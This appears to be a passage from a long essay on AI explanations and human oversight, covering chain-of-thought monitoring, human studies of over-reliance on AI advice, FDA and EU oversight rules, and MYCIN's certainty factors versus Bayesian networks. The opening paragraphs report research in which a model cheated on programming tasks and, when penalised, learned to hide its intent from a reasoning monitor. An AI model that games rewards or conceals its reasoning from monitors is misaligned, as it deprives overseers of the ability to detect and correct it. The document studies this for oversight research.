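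Unfaithful reasoning can still be useful for oversight. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI had one model look for cheating by another on programming tasks. The monitor caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the reasoning and 60% when it saw only the actions. But when the researchers penalised the monitored model for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, it learned to keep cheating without writing the intention down.

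*When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), by Emmons, Jenner and colleagues at Google DeepMind, helps reconcile these findings. A model can use a simple hint without mentioning it. But if a task is too hard to do without intermediate steps, the model has to use the text as working memory, and hiding the important steps becomes much harder. The written reasoning is then closer to MYCIN's trace, because the answer depends on it.

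The models in these experiments are several generations old by late 2026, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current systems. The experiments still show that fluent reasoning can be unfaithful, and that training can widen the gap between fluency and faithfulness. MYCIN required no such experiment because it printed its explanation from the record of the rules it had applied.

### Where a hybrid's trace stops

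A hybrid can combine a faithful trace with a network's abilities, but the trace covers only the explicit part of the system. In the hybrid whose network reads microscope images, asking HOW would lead from the diagnosis to RULE036, and then to the network's report of a gram-negative rod. Asking HOW again could show only that the report came from the network. Similarly, MYCIN's traces ended at the doctor's answers, but someone could then ask the doctor, who might remember that the slide was smudged.

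In other designs, the trace stops at a different point. If a language model drafts the rules, people can follow every rule that led to a conclusion, but not what led the model to write those rules. The model can attach a reason to each rule. That reason may be a reconstruction rather than a record of how the rule came about, but it is still useful because a person can check it against the medical literature. If a formal checker blocks a prescription, the trace shows which limit the dose exceeded, but not why the network proposed that dose. In Bengio's Scientist AI, the trace stops at the probability of each intermediate statement.

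The evidence mostly favours people who put recorded reasons ahead of a readable trace when explaining a decision. MYCIN had readable rules and a faithful trace, but its own builders could not learn from them why a child should not have tetracycline. XPLAIN could answer that type of question because it had stored the reasons along with the program. Long traces do become hard to follow, as sceptics of hybrids say and as Lacave and Díez also note of MYCIN, but length was not the problem with the tetracycline rule, which is a single line.

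The strongest version of that view is too strong, because the format still matters. XPLAIN could keep a true record of its reasons only because it built the adviser out of explicit facts and principles, and no one has a comparable record for the weights of a language model. Explicit structure makes it possible to know that an explanation is faithful, but the builders must also add the reason for each rule and the kind of link it expresses. MYCIN's builders could have done this from the start but mostly did not.

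## Do explanations help people catch a system's mistakes?

An explanation can be faithful and complete and still make no difference to the person who reads it. It can also lead people to follow a system's wrong advice, a habit researchers call over-reliance. Researchers have measured several effects of explanations, and they often treat evidence for one as evidence for another. Explanations may make people like a system more or follow its advice more often, but they help with oversight only if they make people more selective, so that they follow the advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong.

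### Better decisions, fewer errors caught

Suppose a program recommends doses for 100 patients and is right about 80 of them. A pharmacist checks each dose, and accepts 70% of the right ones and 50% of the wrong ones. The developers then add a fluent explanation to every recommendation, and acceptance rises by 15 percentage points for right and wrong doses alike:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
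|---|---|---|
| Right doses accepted (of 80) | 56 | 68 |
| Wrong doses accepted (of 20) | 10 | 13 |
| Errors caught | 10 | 7 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 66 | 75 |

The pharmacist now accepts 81 recommendations instead of 66, so a survey would probably show that trust has risen. The pharmacist also makes more correct decisions, but three more patients get a wrong dose because the explanations don't help the pharmacist tell right doses from wrong ones. Decisions improve only because the pharmacist follows the program more often and it is usually right. If it were right half the time, the same change in behaviour would leave the number of correct decisions unchanged at 60.

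The explanations prevent 12 needless rejections but let through 3 more errors, so they do more harm than good if a missed error is more than four times as bad as a needless rejection. A missed error probably is that much worse when the drug is dangerous. A study that reports only trust or overall accuracy therefore isn't enough to judge whether an explanation helps with oversight.

### What the studies of expert systems measured

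The belief that doctors need explanations rests partly on a survey. Teach and Shortliffe (1981), in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, asked 146 physicians what they would require of a computer program that gave medical advice. Eighty-five had signed up for a course on medical computing at Stanford, and the rest taught at its medical school or practised nearby. They rated 15 possible requirements on a scale from -2 to 2. The program's ability to explain its decisions ranked first, with an average of 1.42, while never making an incorrect diagnosis ranked second to last, with -0.45.

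These physicians would tolerate some mistakes, but they wanted the system to give reasons for its advice. That is sensible if doctors use the reasons to find the mistakes, but Teach and Shortliffe asked only about attitudes. They also recommended that a system justify its advice in terms that are "understandable and persuasive", which are different aims. A doctor who finds every explanation persuasive will catch fewer errors than one who gets no explanation.

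Ye and Johnson (1995), in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, measured persuasion directly by having twenty practising auditors evaluate the conclusions of a simulated expert system. The system could offer a trace of its reasoning, a justification, or an account of its strategy. The explanations made the advice more acceptable, and justifications changed the auditors' attitudes most. Clancey found that MYCIN's rules lacked justifications, so the most informative kind of explanation may also be the most persuasive. Ye and Johnson expected the same result in other fields where decisions have serious consequences and are hard to check. In such fields, it is also hard to tell whether the extra acceptance was deserved.

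*An Evaluation of Explanations of Probabilistic Inference* (Suermondt and Cooper, 1993) reports an experiment that came closer to measuring oversight. It used ALARM, a Bayesian network of 37 variables that helped anaesthetists interpret monitor readings during surgery. A second program, INSITE, explained ALARM's conclusions by showing which findings supported a diagnosis, which conflicted with it, and how each finding affected it through the network. For each of 10 written cases, six residents and seven medical students recorded their own diagnoses, consulted ALARM, and then gave their diagnoses again. Each person had INSITE's explanations for half of the cases.

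When people used ALARM alone, they added a new wrong diagnosis in 7 of 65 assessments, compared with 1 of 65 when they also had explanations. Their confidence rose in 31 assessments with explanations and in 19 without. They also judged ALARM's model too simple in 24 assessments with explanations and in 14 without, though a difference of this size could be due to chance.

However, Suermondt and Cooper had chosen only cases that ALARM diagnosed correctly, because they did not want to mislead the participants. Anyone who moved closer to ALARM's diagnosis therefore became more accurate. The experiment is good evidence that explanations can help people accept sound advice they might otherwise have misunderstood. But Suermondt and Cooper said they did not know whether INSITE would create false confidence when ALARM was wrong.

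### Explanations written by language models

Later experiments deliberately included wrong advice. In 2021 Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people agree with an AI more often, whether or not it was right. Several experiments published in 2026 tested whether this also holds for explanations from language models.

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people in Germany and Austria to judge whether the prices of used cars were reasonable. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 gave a verdict on each car, based on photographs and technical specifications, and was right for 75% of the cars shown. One group of participants saw only this verdict. A second group also saw a written explanation. A third saw two further verdicts instead, one based on the photographs alone and one on the specifications alone. A fourth saw all three verdicts, each with an explanation.

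| What people saw | Followed right advice | Overrode wrong advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main verdict only | 68% | 44% | 62% |
| With separate verdicts | 72% | 36% | 63% |
| With an explanation | 72% | 40% | 64% |
| With both | 77% | 35% | 67% |

The pattern is much like the pharmacist's. People who saw more made slightly better decisions because they followed the advice more often. The effect of explanations on how often people overrode wrong advice was too small to distinguish from chance, but the separate verdicts clearly made people override it less often. All four groups would have done better by following every verdict, which would have given them a score of 75%.

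The separate verdicts had this effect because people took agreement between them as confirmation. Mishra and colleagues had selected the cars so that the main verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not the verdicts agreed. Agreement would be a good sign in many real systems, so the participants' mistake was understandable. More worryingly, they became no more careful when the two verdicts visibly conflicted. An overseer who can see a system's intermediate results may therefore use them only when they are reassuring.

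A smaller experiment compared several kinds of explanation. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high school graduates questions from an Indian entrance exam for engineering, most of which they could not solve with confidence. Each person judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four of them wrong. There were 25 people in each group:

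| What came with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that written reasoning persuades people regardless of whether the answer is correct. But in their data, people who read the reasoning accepted many more right answers and no more wrong ones. Those who read a one-sided argument accepted more of both. People accepted the fewest wrong answers when they read arguments on both sides, which supports Lenat and Marcus's requirement that an AI set out the case for and against each answer. However, each percentage is based on only about 100 judgements, so a fall of 7 points could easily be chance.

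The participants were poor judges of which explanations had helped them. They accepted 87% of the answers when they rated the model's reasoning as helpful and 36% when they rated it as unhelpful, but their judgements were correct more often in the second case (67%, compared with 56%). A developer who used these ratings to improve the explanations might make them more convincing and leave people worse at spotting errors.

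### When explanations did help

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports the best result for language models. In one experiment, 80 people answered logic questions from the American law school admission test, with advice from ChatGPT that was right 60% of the time. Of those who saw only its answers, 62.5% agreed when it was right, and 27.5% found the correct answer when it was wrong. With the model's explanations, these figures rose to 89.2% and 47.5%, and people answered 72.5% of the questions correctly, more than the model alone. Explanations written by human experts helped much less.

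The same team got a different result with visual puzzles, in which people work out the missing panel of a pattern. The team had 27 people answer alone, then showed them an AI's answer, and then an explanation. Accuracy rose from 37% to about 50% when people saw the answer. The explanation raised their confidence but not their accuracy. In a second puzzle experiment, people who had a language model's explanation recovered from 16% of its errors, though the differences between groups could have been due to chance.

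One likely reason is that a logic question contains everything a reader needs to check the argument. If the explanation draws a conclusion from the second sentence, the reader can look at that sentence. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites a similar argument by Fok and Weld that explanations rarely improve joint performance because they don't help people verify the answer. This would also explain the weaker results with the engineering questions, where people needed to know enough physics to check the arguments.

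Links to evidence can make checking easier. In experiments reported in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), participants judged a chatbot's claims about a dataset, sometimes with citations to the analysis behind them. Citations tended to make correct claims seem more accurate and incorrect claims seem less accurate, and oversight requires both effects. But people have to follow the links to check the evidence. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that explanations with links to sources reduced over-reliance in some earlier studies, although few people looked at the sources.

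Cohen and colleagues also tested whether people benefit from seeing probabilities, as users of a Bayesian network or of Scientist AI would. On the logic questions, people who saw the model's probability for each possible answer did no better overall than those who saw only its choice. On the puzzles, people who saw the probabilities had the highest accuracy of any group, 60.5%, but again the lead could have been due to chance.

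The team then calculated what would have happened if a program had used the probabilities instead, accepting the AI's answer when they strongly favored one option and keeping the person's answer otherwise. As in the pharmacist's case, accuracy would have risen, to 69.5%, but the share of AI errors corrected would have fallen from 37.5% to 31.2%.

### Concepts that people can inspect and change

Supporters of hybrid systems, which researchers call "neurosymbolic", expect explicit concepts to work better than free text. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (Scaraggi, Passarella and Conti, 2026) proposes that people and AI systems communicate through symbols with meanings both can use. The paper gives semi-autonomous driving and sorting security alerts as examples, but it does not report a test of whether this approach helps users catch mistakes.

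Researchers have run such tests on a simple kind of hybrid called a concept bottleneck model. A neural network first detects which named concepts are present in the input, and a second part predicts the answer from those concepts alone. To identify a bird, for example, the network might detect a striped chest and a white throat, and a formula would predict the species from them. If the network has missed the stripes, a user can switch that concept on and see whether the prediction changes. MYCIN users could do something similar by correcting an answer they had given.

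Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested these models on 705 people in two studies. In the first, 363 people classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent. The model used six concepts, such as time pressure and a request for a reply, and correctly classified 80% of the emails shown. Participants scored 76% without help, 81% when they saw only the model's verdict, and 83% when they also saw its concepts.

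The differences were larger for emails that the model got wrong. People who saw only the verdict judged 55% of these emails correctly, and those who also saw the concepts judged 68% correctly. The evidence for this improvement is thin, since the result only just passed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The second study used two species of sparrow. Across both studies, Bogani and colleagues found that the models improved people's accuracy only when the task seemed difficult, the concepts were easy to identify, and people changed the concepts to see what happened.

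Many people don't adjust a model's concepts even when they can. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of concept-based models with 12 clinicians diagnosing skin conditions and 104 other people playing blackjack. Only 7 of the clinicians, and 23 of the 52 blackjack players who had the option, used a slider to adjust the concepts. When people could see the concepts, they agreed with the models more often but were not significantly more accurate. Adjusting the concepts often increased people's trust in a model, and this trust was sometimes misplaced.

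In the blackjack study, some players had a model that often misread aces and sevens because its training cards had used a different design for them. Encouragingly, about two thirds of all adjustments were to this less accurate model, so at least some players noticed that something was wrong. A card's value is easy to check by looking at it, but whether an email conveys "time pressure" is more a matter of opinion, and a clinician may disagree with the model about whether a patch of skin counts as a plaque.

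### Rules that assume people will review the reasons

Some laws rely on people to catch a system's errors by reviewing its reasons. Under a 2016 US law, certain software that advises health professionals is exempt from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that professionals must be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) kept this condition when it revised its guidance in January 2026. It recommends that developers describe in plain language how the software works, what data it depends on and how they tested it. The FDA does not expect clinicians to be able to review a recommendation independently when they must act within moments.

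Under the 2026 revision, the FDA also no longer intends to enforce the device rules against software that offers a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met. This saves doctors from reading pointless alternatives, but it also removes a reminder that the program might be wrong.

MYCIN would probably have met the condition on independent review, since a doctor could read every rule behind its advice. A language model that gives a well-written but unfaithful rationale might appear to meet it too, and a doctor would need knowledge and time to check that rationale.

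Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. These requirements were originally due to apply from August 2026 to uses such as hiring and credit, and from August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. There is little experience so far of how well the article works.

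Article 14 is stricter for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. At least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though EU or national law can waive this for police and border authorities. Two people who each missed 60% of false matches would both miss only 36% if their mistakes were independent. But they would often make the same mistake, because they would be looking at the same images and output.

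The experiments give little reason to assume that people who can review a recommendation will catch its errors. In the used-car study, people who could see explanations as well as the photographs and specifications still followed about 62% of the wrong advice. On the logic questions, people with the most helpful explanations left more than half of the model's errors uncorrected. Even with the concepts displayed, people repeated about a third of the email model's mistakes.

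Hardly any of the participants in these experiments were professionals doing their own jobs. A doctor knows more than most of them did and is responsible for the patient. But a doctor also has less time, and medical software good enough to sell should make mistakes less often than the AI in these experiments, which was wrong in 20% to 50% of cases. Someone who rarely sees an error may stop looking for one. So the results could be too pessimistic or too optimistic about clinical practice, and only tests with clinicians can show which.

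The FDA's condition is still useful, because a doctor who can't see the basis for a recommendation can't review it. Regulators could also require developers to plant errors in realistic cases and report how many the intended users catch and how much good advice they reject.

### Which view the experiments favour

These experiments mainly suggest that explanations have to suit the person and the task. Free text from a language model helped people catch errors in logic questions but not in visual puzzles. Explicit concepts helped with emails but produced no significant gain for clinicians or blackjack players. In each case, whether the explanation came from a structured system seems to have mattered less than whether people could check it against something they could see or already knew.

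The email study is some evidence that separate concepts are easier to check than a page of fluent prose, which supports the case for explicit structure. But none of these studies compared a hybrid with an ordinary language model on the same cases, with equally careful explanations from both, so they can't show that hybrids are easier to oversee.

Sceptics could also use these studies to argue against every form of human review. In the used-car study, people who overrode the advice were more than twice as likely to turn a right answer into a wrong one as to correct an error. As AI systems improve, this ratio will tend to get worse unless people become much better at choosing when to intervene. Review may still be worthwhile if it prevents rare but disastrous errors, which hardly affect average accuracy.

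Mueller and colleagues mention an experiment with a simulated diagnostic system in which explanations affected users' trust and satisfaction only at critical moments, such as when the system was making an error or changing its diagnosis. Developers might therefore do better to save explanations for these moments than to attach one to every answer. They would need to test this on users, but such tests can be cheap. Mishra and colleagues paid their 240 participants £2.50 each, or £600 in total.

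## How certainty factors failed and Bayesian networks replaced them

MYCIN attached a certainty factor to each conclusion to give the doctor some idea of how far to rely on it. The number could do this only if it reflected the weight of the evidence, but MYCIN could count one observation several times. Changing the formula for combining certainty factors could not have prevented this on its own. To solve the problem, many researchers came to prefer Bayesian networks, which use the probability theory that MYCIN's builders had rejected.

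### Why MYCIN's builders turned away from probability

DENDRAL's rules either applied or did not, so they needed no numbers for degrees of belief. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter of the MYCIN group's 1984 book, reports that the doctors Cohen and Axline used less definite terms, saying that a finding "suggests" a conclusion or "lends credence to" it. The group first planned to turn such phrases into probabilities and combine them with Bayes' theorem, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

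Bayes' theorem requires figures for how common each organism is and how often each finding occurs with each organism. For 25 organisms and 50 findings, the second set alone contains 1,250 figures, even if the findings are independent once the organism is known. Without that assumption, the builders would have needed figures for combinations of findings. Data on this scale rarely existed, and *Major Lessons from This Work* says that the group could not get so many numbers from its experts.

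The experts also disliked that a probability for a hypothesis implies a probability for its opposite. RULE036 gives 0.6 for *Bacteroides*. If that were a probability, the same evidence would give 0.4 to the organism not being *Bacteroides*, although the experts saw no evidence against *Bacteroides* in it. Gordon and Shortliffe write in *The Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence* that the builders therefore required that partial support for a hypothesis not count as partial support for its opposite.

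Probability theory can meet this requirement if we look at how the evidence changes a probability. Suppose 5% of such organisms are *Bacteroides*, and the evidence raises the probability for this organism to 60%. The probability that it is something else falls from 95% to 40%, so the 40% is doubt that the evidence has reduced.

### The definition and the combining rule

Edward Shortliffe and Bruce Buchanan defined the certainty factor as a change in belief. The philosopher Patrick Suppes, who was on Shortliffe's thesis committee, pressed them to relate it to probability. He also asked whether they were modelling how doctors think or how they ought to think. They replied that they were doing neither, and that they wanted a program that reached good decisions in a way doctors could follow.

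For evidence e that supports a hypothesis h, their definition is:

> CF = (P(h | e) − P(h)) / (1 − P(h))

P(h) is the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence, and P(h | e) is the probability after it. When the evidence supports the hypothesis, the certainty factor is the share of the doubt that the evidence removes. Evidence against the hypothesis lowers its probability, so the numerator and the certainty factor are negative. The denominator is then P(h).

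If two rules support the same conclusion with certainty factors x and y, MYCIN combines them as follows:

> x + y(1 − x)

The second rule removes a share y of the doubt that the first one left.

To test this, suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 patients have an infection. Two laboratory findings each occur in 60% of infected patients and 10% of the others, so each finding is six times as common with the infection as without it (a likelihood ratio of 6). The findings are also conditionally independent, which means that among infected patients, and likewise among uninfected patients, having one finding doesn't change the probability of having the other.

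The first finding occurs in 600 infected and 900 uninfected patients, so a patient with it has a 40% chance of infection. Both findings occur together in 360 infected and 90 uninfected patients, so a patient with both has an 80% chance. But if the second finding is only another copy of the first laboratory report, it adds no information and the chance stays at 40%.

| Evidence | Chance of infection | CF by the definition | CF by the combining rule |
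|---|---|---|---|
| One finding | 40% | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Two independent findings | 80% | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| The same finding twice | 40% | 0.33 | 0.56 |

The combining rule is too cautious about independent findings and too confident about a repeated one. Adams (1976), in *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors*, explains the first error. The rule follows from probability theory only if the findings are also independent in the population as a whole. About 225 of the 10,000 patients would then have both findings, but in this example 450 do, because the infection makes both more likely.

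The second error is harder to fix. The rule receives the same two numbers, 0.33 and 0.33, in both cases, so any formula that uses only those numbers must give the same answer. To tell the cases apart, a program needs to know where the second finding came from.

### One contrary rule against nine

MYCIN originally kept two totals for each hypothesis, one for supporting evidence and one for contrary evidence, and subtracted the second from the first. Eight or nine rules with certainty factors between 0.4 and 0.8 could bring the supporting total to about 0.999. A single contrary rule of 0.8 then had a dramatic effect:

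> 0.999 − 0.8 = 0.199

MYCIN treated any certainty factor of 0.2 or less as unknown. Its developers had added this threshold to save time and spare doctors pointless questions, but it meant that one contrary rule could cancel all the others, which occasionally led the program to a wrong conclusion.

In about 1977, William van Melle changed the formula to divide the difference by 1 minus the smaller of the two totals. The same evidence now gave 0.199 / 0.2, or about 0.99, so the contrary rule barely mattered any more.

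This is reasonable if each of the nine rules contributes something new. Suppose instead that each has a certainty factor of 0.5 and all nine restate one observation. They combine to 0.998, and the contrary rule reduces this only to 0.99. If MYCIN counted the observation once, it would combine 0.5 with −0.8 and get −0.6, which is evidence against the hypothesis. The new formula prevented one contrary rule from cancelling many supporting ones, but it made repeated evidence harder to overturn.

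Many weak rules could add up to high certainty, as when ten rules with certainty factors of 0.2 combined to give 0.89. MYCIN's rule format could make this worse. It did not accept a rule of the form "if A or B or C, conclude D", so an expert had to write three rules instead. If each had a certainty factor of 0.6 and all three conditions held, the result was 0.94, although the expert might have given a single combined rule only 0.6. The group knew of this problem but never changed the program, because no clear need arose.

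### Rules that only looked independent

The group argued about such problems by email in February and March 1976. Victor Yu, who was writing the meningitis rules, gave many clinical findings certainty factors of 0.05, 0.1 or 0.15. None of these would pass the threshold alone, but he expected several together to pass it. Carli Scott reported that Yu had adjusted various rules until his scale worked with the threshold and the combining rule, and had then kept to that scale.

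Clancey objected that small factors of this kind made the rules depend on each other. He suspected that some of Yu's rules succeeded only as a group, and that their conclusion belonged in a single rule. Jan Aikins wondered whether a doctor in Boston could add a meningitis rule without harming the system. Yu answered that his scale would make this easier. He thought it likely that an outsider's new rule could make the system malfunction if it were added to the older rules for blood infections.

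A few days later, Clancey circulated a memo with three rules for deciding whether to carry an umbrella:

- If the forecast gives a 20% chance of rain, expect rain (0.1).
- If it is summer, expect rain (−0.9).
- If there are many clouds, expect rain (0.1).

When all three conditions held, the formula of the time gave −0.71, strong evidence against rain. Clancey would have given 0.5, because clouds and a forecast of possible rain mean much more in summer, when both are unusual. Van Melle's later formula would have given −0.88, even further from Clancey's figure. Clancey admitted he had long assumed that "because a rule looks like a discrete object it is necessarily modular". A reviewer could accept each of the three rules without noticing that together they give a bad answer.

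The builders also included overlapping evidence on purpose. A high fever and a high white cell count both indicate a severe infection, and MYCIN used both so that it could still reach a conclusion if one was missing. When both were present, the program could count the shared information twice. The builders combined related findings in single rules where they could, and otherwise adjusted the certainty factors by hand. But a factor low enough to allow for overlap was too low when only one of the findings was available.

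Clancey had noticed that certainty factors also mixed belief in a diagnosis with the danger of missing it. For instance, MYCIN gave extra weight to *Pseudomonas* in patients with burns, because it is often fatal and resists most common antibiotics. A low factor could also mean that the expert was unsure of the rule. *Major Lessons from This Work* concludes that certainty factors are better understood as measures of how important it is to act on a conclusion, and calls the attempt to give them a theoretical justification "flawed".

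Keeping likelihood and danger separate would have required more precision than the experts were willing or able to provide. But when one number combines the two, nobody can check it against the frequency of infections. If two rules both include the danger of *Pseudomonas*, the system may also count that danger twice.

### What the critics showed

Adams gave an example in which certainty factors rank two hypotheses in the wrong order. If evidence raises the probability of one from 80% to 90% and of the other from 20% to 80%, their certainty factors are 0.5 and 0.75, so the less probable hypothesis ranks first. The wrong order usually did not matter in MYCIN because the program recommended treatment for a group of leading candidates, which often included the right one.

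Adams also objected that MYCIN gave two conditions joined by "and" the lower of their two certainty factors. If one organism had 0.6 for streptococcus and 0.5 for *E. coli*, MYCIN would give 0.5 to the statement that it was both, which is impossible. Adams thought MYCIN performed well despite such faults because its chains of reasoning were short and its hypotheses simple.

*Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (Heckerman, 1985) showed that the original definition of certainty factors can make a conclusion depend on the order of the evidence. Suppose a hypothesis has a probability of 40%, one finding has a certainty factor of 0.7, and another has −0.5. If we apply the positive finding first, the probability rises to 82% and then falls to 41%. If we apply the negative finding first, it falls to 20% and then rises to 76%. MYCIN's later formula for combining evidence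 gives the same result in either order, so it cannot match the definition.

Heckerman kept the formula and looked for definitions of the certainty factor that would fit it. One that fits exactly is 1 − 1/λ for supporting evidence, where λ is the likelihood ratio. In the infection example, each finding then has a factor of 0.83. Two such factors combine to 0.97, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 36 and the correct probability of 80%.

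So MYCIN's formula can be correct for independent evidence, but only if the experts supply numbers that fit Heckerman's measure. The MYCIN group had asked them vaguer questions about how strongly they believed a conclusion. Heckerman thought their answers were closer to the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence, which differs from both his measure and the original one.

Even a correct certainty factor can mislead someone who reads it as a probability. In Heckerman's example from *The Certainty-Factor Model*, two neighbours each phone Mr. Holmes to say that his burglar alarm is ringing. Three rules together give burglary a certainty factor of 0.94. Heckerman also gives probabilities for the story, in which the chance of a burglary is 1 in 10,000 before the calls. The two calls make the odds about 16 times higher, which corresponds to a certainty factor of 0.94, but the probability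 of a burglary is still only 0.16%.

Holmes then hears a radio report of an earthquake, which can set off his alarm. With Heckerman's probabilities, the chance of a burglary falls to 0.06%, although the chance that the alarm really rang goes up. The earthquake accounts for the alarm, much as leukaemia accounts for a rash that might otherwise suggest *Neisseria*. But under MYCIN's approach, the rule "if the alarm rang, conclude burglary" would apply whatever had set off the alarm, so the earthquake report would make a burglary look more likely.

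An engineer might add a rule that an earthquake is evidence against burglary. That rule would be wrong on a day when nobody had phoned Holmes about an alarm, because the earthquake would then have no bearing on whether there had been a burglary. To get every case right, the engineer would need separate rules for the different combinations of calls and news.

*On the Expressiveness of Rule-based Systems for Reasoning with Uncertainty* (Heckerman and Horvitz, 1987) gives a simpler example of the same difficulty. Someone hands you one of three jars at random. The first contains one black and one white jelly bean, the second two white ones, and the third two black ones. You draw a bean, put it back, and draw again.

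If the first bean is black, the probability that you have the mixed jar stays at one third, so the rule "if black, conclude mixed jar" should have a certainty factor of 0. If you have already drawn a white bean, a black one proves that you have the mixed jar, so the same rule should have a factor of 1. No single number can be right in both cases. The strength of an uncertain rule can depend on what you already know, whereas a rule such as "parallel lines do not meet" stays true whatever else you learn.

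MYCIN's combining rule requires evidence to be conditionally independent both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. This is almost impossible with three or more competing hypotheses, and MYCIN had many more. Heckerman also found that the approach works properly only when the rules form a tree, with no second path from the evidence to a conclusion. He stressed that real applications rarely satisfy these assumptions. MYCIN still gave good advice, and a 1979 test showed that its choice of treatment seldom depended on precise certainty factors.

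### PROSPECTOR and the other rivals

PROSPECTOR stayed closer to probability theory than MYCIN did. It started with odds for each statement and multiplied them by a likelihood ratio when evidence came in. For the two independent findings in the infection example, this method gives the correct 80%. It also gives 80% when the second finding repeats the first, which is further from the truth than MYCIN's result.

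PROSPECTOR's experts had to supply a starting probability for each statement, and these often contradicted each other. For example, a geologist might say that 10% of sites contain ore and that 30% contain a certain altered rock. If ore occurs at 40% of sites with this rock and 5% of those without it, then 15.5% of all sites must contain ore, not 10%. The builders adjusted the updating method to tolerate such contradictions instead of making the experts resolve them. In 1976 Shortliffe considered a similar scheme for MYCIN, but the group was short of time and the program was already performing well.

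Dempster-Shafer theory, which the statisticians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s, distinguishes a lack of evidence from evidence on both sides. It can also assign belief to a group of hypotheses without dividing it among them. For example, if a stain shows that an organism is gram-negative, that result can count as evidence for the whole gram-negative group without favoring any member.

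Gordon and Shortliffe compare MYCIN's certainty factors with Dempster's rule in a case where one piece of evidence supports *Pseudomonas* at 0.4 and another opposes it at 0.8. MYCIN combines these into a single figure of −0.67. Dempster's rule gives 0.12 for *Pseudomonas* and 0.71 against it, and leaves 0.18 uncommitted. If both pieces of evidence had the same strength, MYCIN would return 0, as if there were no evidence. Dempster's rule would show that the evidence conflicts, which could prompt a doctor to look for a mistake.

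However, when two rules support the same organism, Dempster's rule reduces to MYCIN's formula, so it too counts a repeated finding twice. The calculations can also become very slow, because *n* possible organisms form 2ⁿ groups. Gordon and Shortliffe adapted a fast method, published by Jeffrey Barnett in 1981, for rules that each concern one organism, as MYCIN's did. The method would have lost its speed with rules about whole families of organisms, which were one of the theory's main attractions. The group never built the theory into MYCIN.

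Fuzzy logic, which Lotfi Zadeh introduced in the 1960s, deals with vague words. A patient with a temperature of 38.5°C might have a "high fever" to degree 0.7, even though the temperature is known exactly. Probability deals with uncertainty about facts, such as which organism caused the fever. Some of MYCIN's questions concerned vague matters, including whether an earlier dose had been "adequate", but its developers thought a full fuzzy treatment would add unnecessary detail. A doctor could instead answer "yes" with a certainty of 0.7.

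The computer scientist Paul Cohen proposed in his 1983 thesis that programs should store the reasons for believing or doubting a conclusion, which he called endorsements. An endorsement could record that two reports came from the same laboratory, which was information MYCIN's formula lacked. An overseer could learn more from an endorsement than from a number. But a program would still need a way to weigh several good reasons on one side against a few better ones on the other.

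Cohen, Shafer and Shenoy later discussed functions that builders could modify to control how evidence is combined, including tables that give a degree of belief for every combination of evidence. A builder could use such a table to specify that a repeated finding adds nothing. But if each piece of evidence can have five values, a table for four pieces needs 625 entries.

Peter Cheeseman argued in *In Defense of Probability* (1985) that these alternatives were unnecessary. Many researchers thought of probability as a frequency in repeated trials and concluded that it was useless where nobody had collected data. Cheeseman treated it as a measure of reasonable belief, which an expert can estimate even for a single event. He also thought that critics often confused a change in probability with the probability itself, as in the experts' objection to RULE036.

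Supporters of probability also relied on a 1946 result by the physicist Richard Cox, who derived the rules of probability from a few assumptions about how any numerical measure of belief should behave. Supporters of Dempster-Shafer theory reject the assumption that a single number can represent belief in a statement, because they want to represent ignorance separately. Cox's argument is strong if we accept his assumptions, but it did not remove the practical obstacle that had discouraged MYCIN's builders, since experts still had to provide the numbers and a computer still had to combine them.

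### How a Bayesian network treats a repeated finding

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, did much to make probability practical for expert systems. In the networks he developed in the 1980s, each variable has a table that gives its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables with arrows pointing to it. Multiplying the relevant entry from each table gives the probability of any complete set of values for the variables. A missing arrow between two variables represents the assumption that neither directly influences the other.

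For two independent findings, the builder draws one arrow from the infection to each finding, and the network gives the correct 80%. If two reports describe the same laboratory result, the builder draws the arrows differently:

> infection → laboratory result → report A and report B

If the reports always copy the result correctly, report B adds no information once report A has established the result, so the probability of infection stays at 40%.

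The network can also handle reports that only partly repeat each other. If two reports of the same laboratory result each have an independent 5% chance of recording it wrongly, one positive report gives a 32% chance of infection and two give 39%. The second report helps because it makes a copying error less likely. Further positive reports bring the chance closer to 40% but not above it, because even a laboratory result known to be positive gives only a 40% chance of infection.

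In Heckerman's example of this structure, radio, television and newspapers all report that the Chernobyl disaster killed thousands of people. The reports seem to confirm each other until we learn that they all relied on one telephone interview. Bengio's Scientist AI would also have to distinguish independent sources from those that copied another source.

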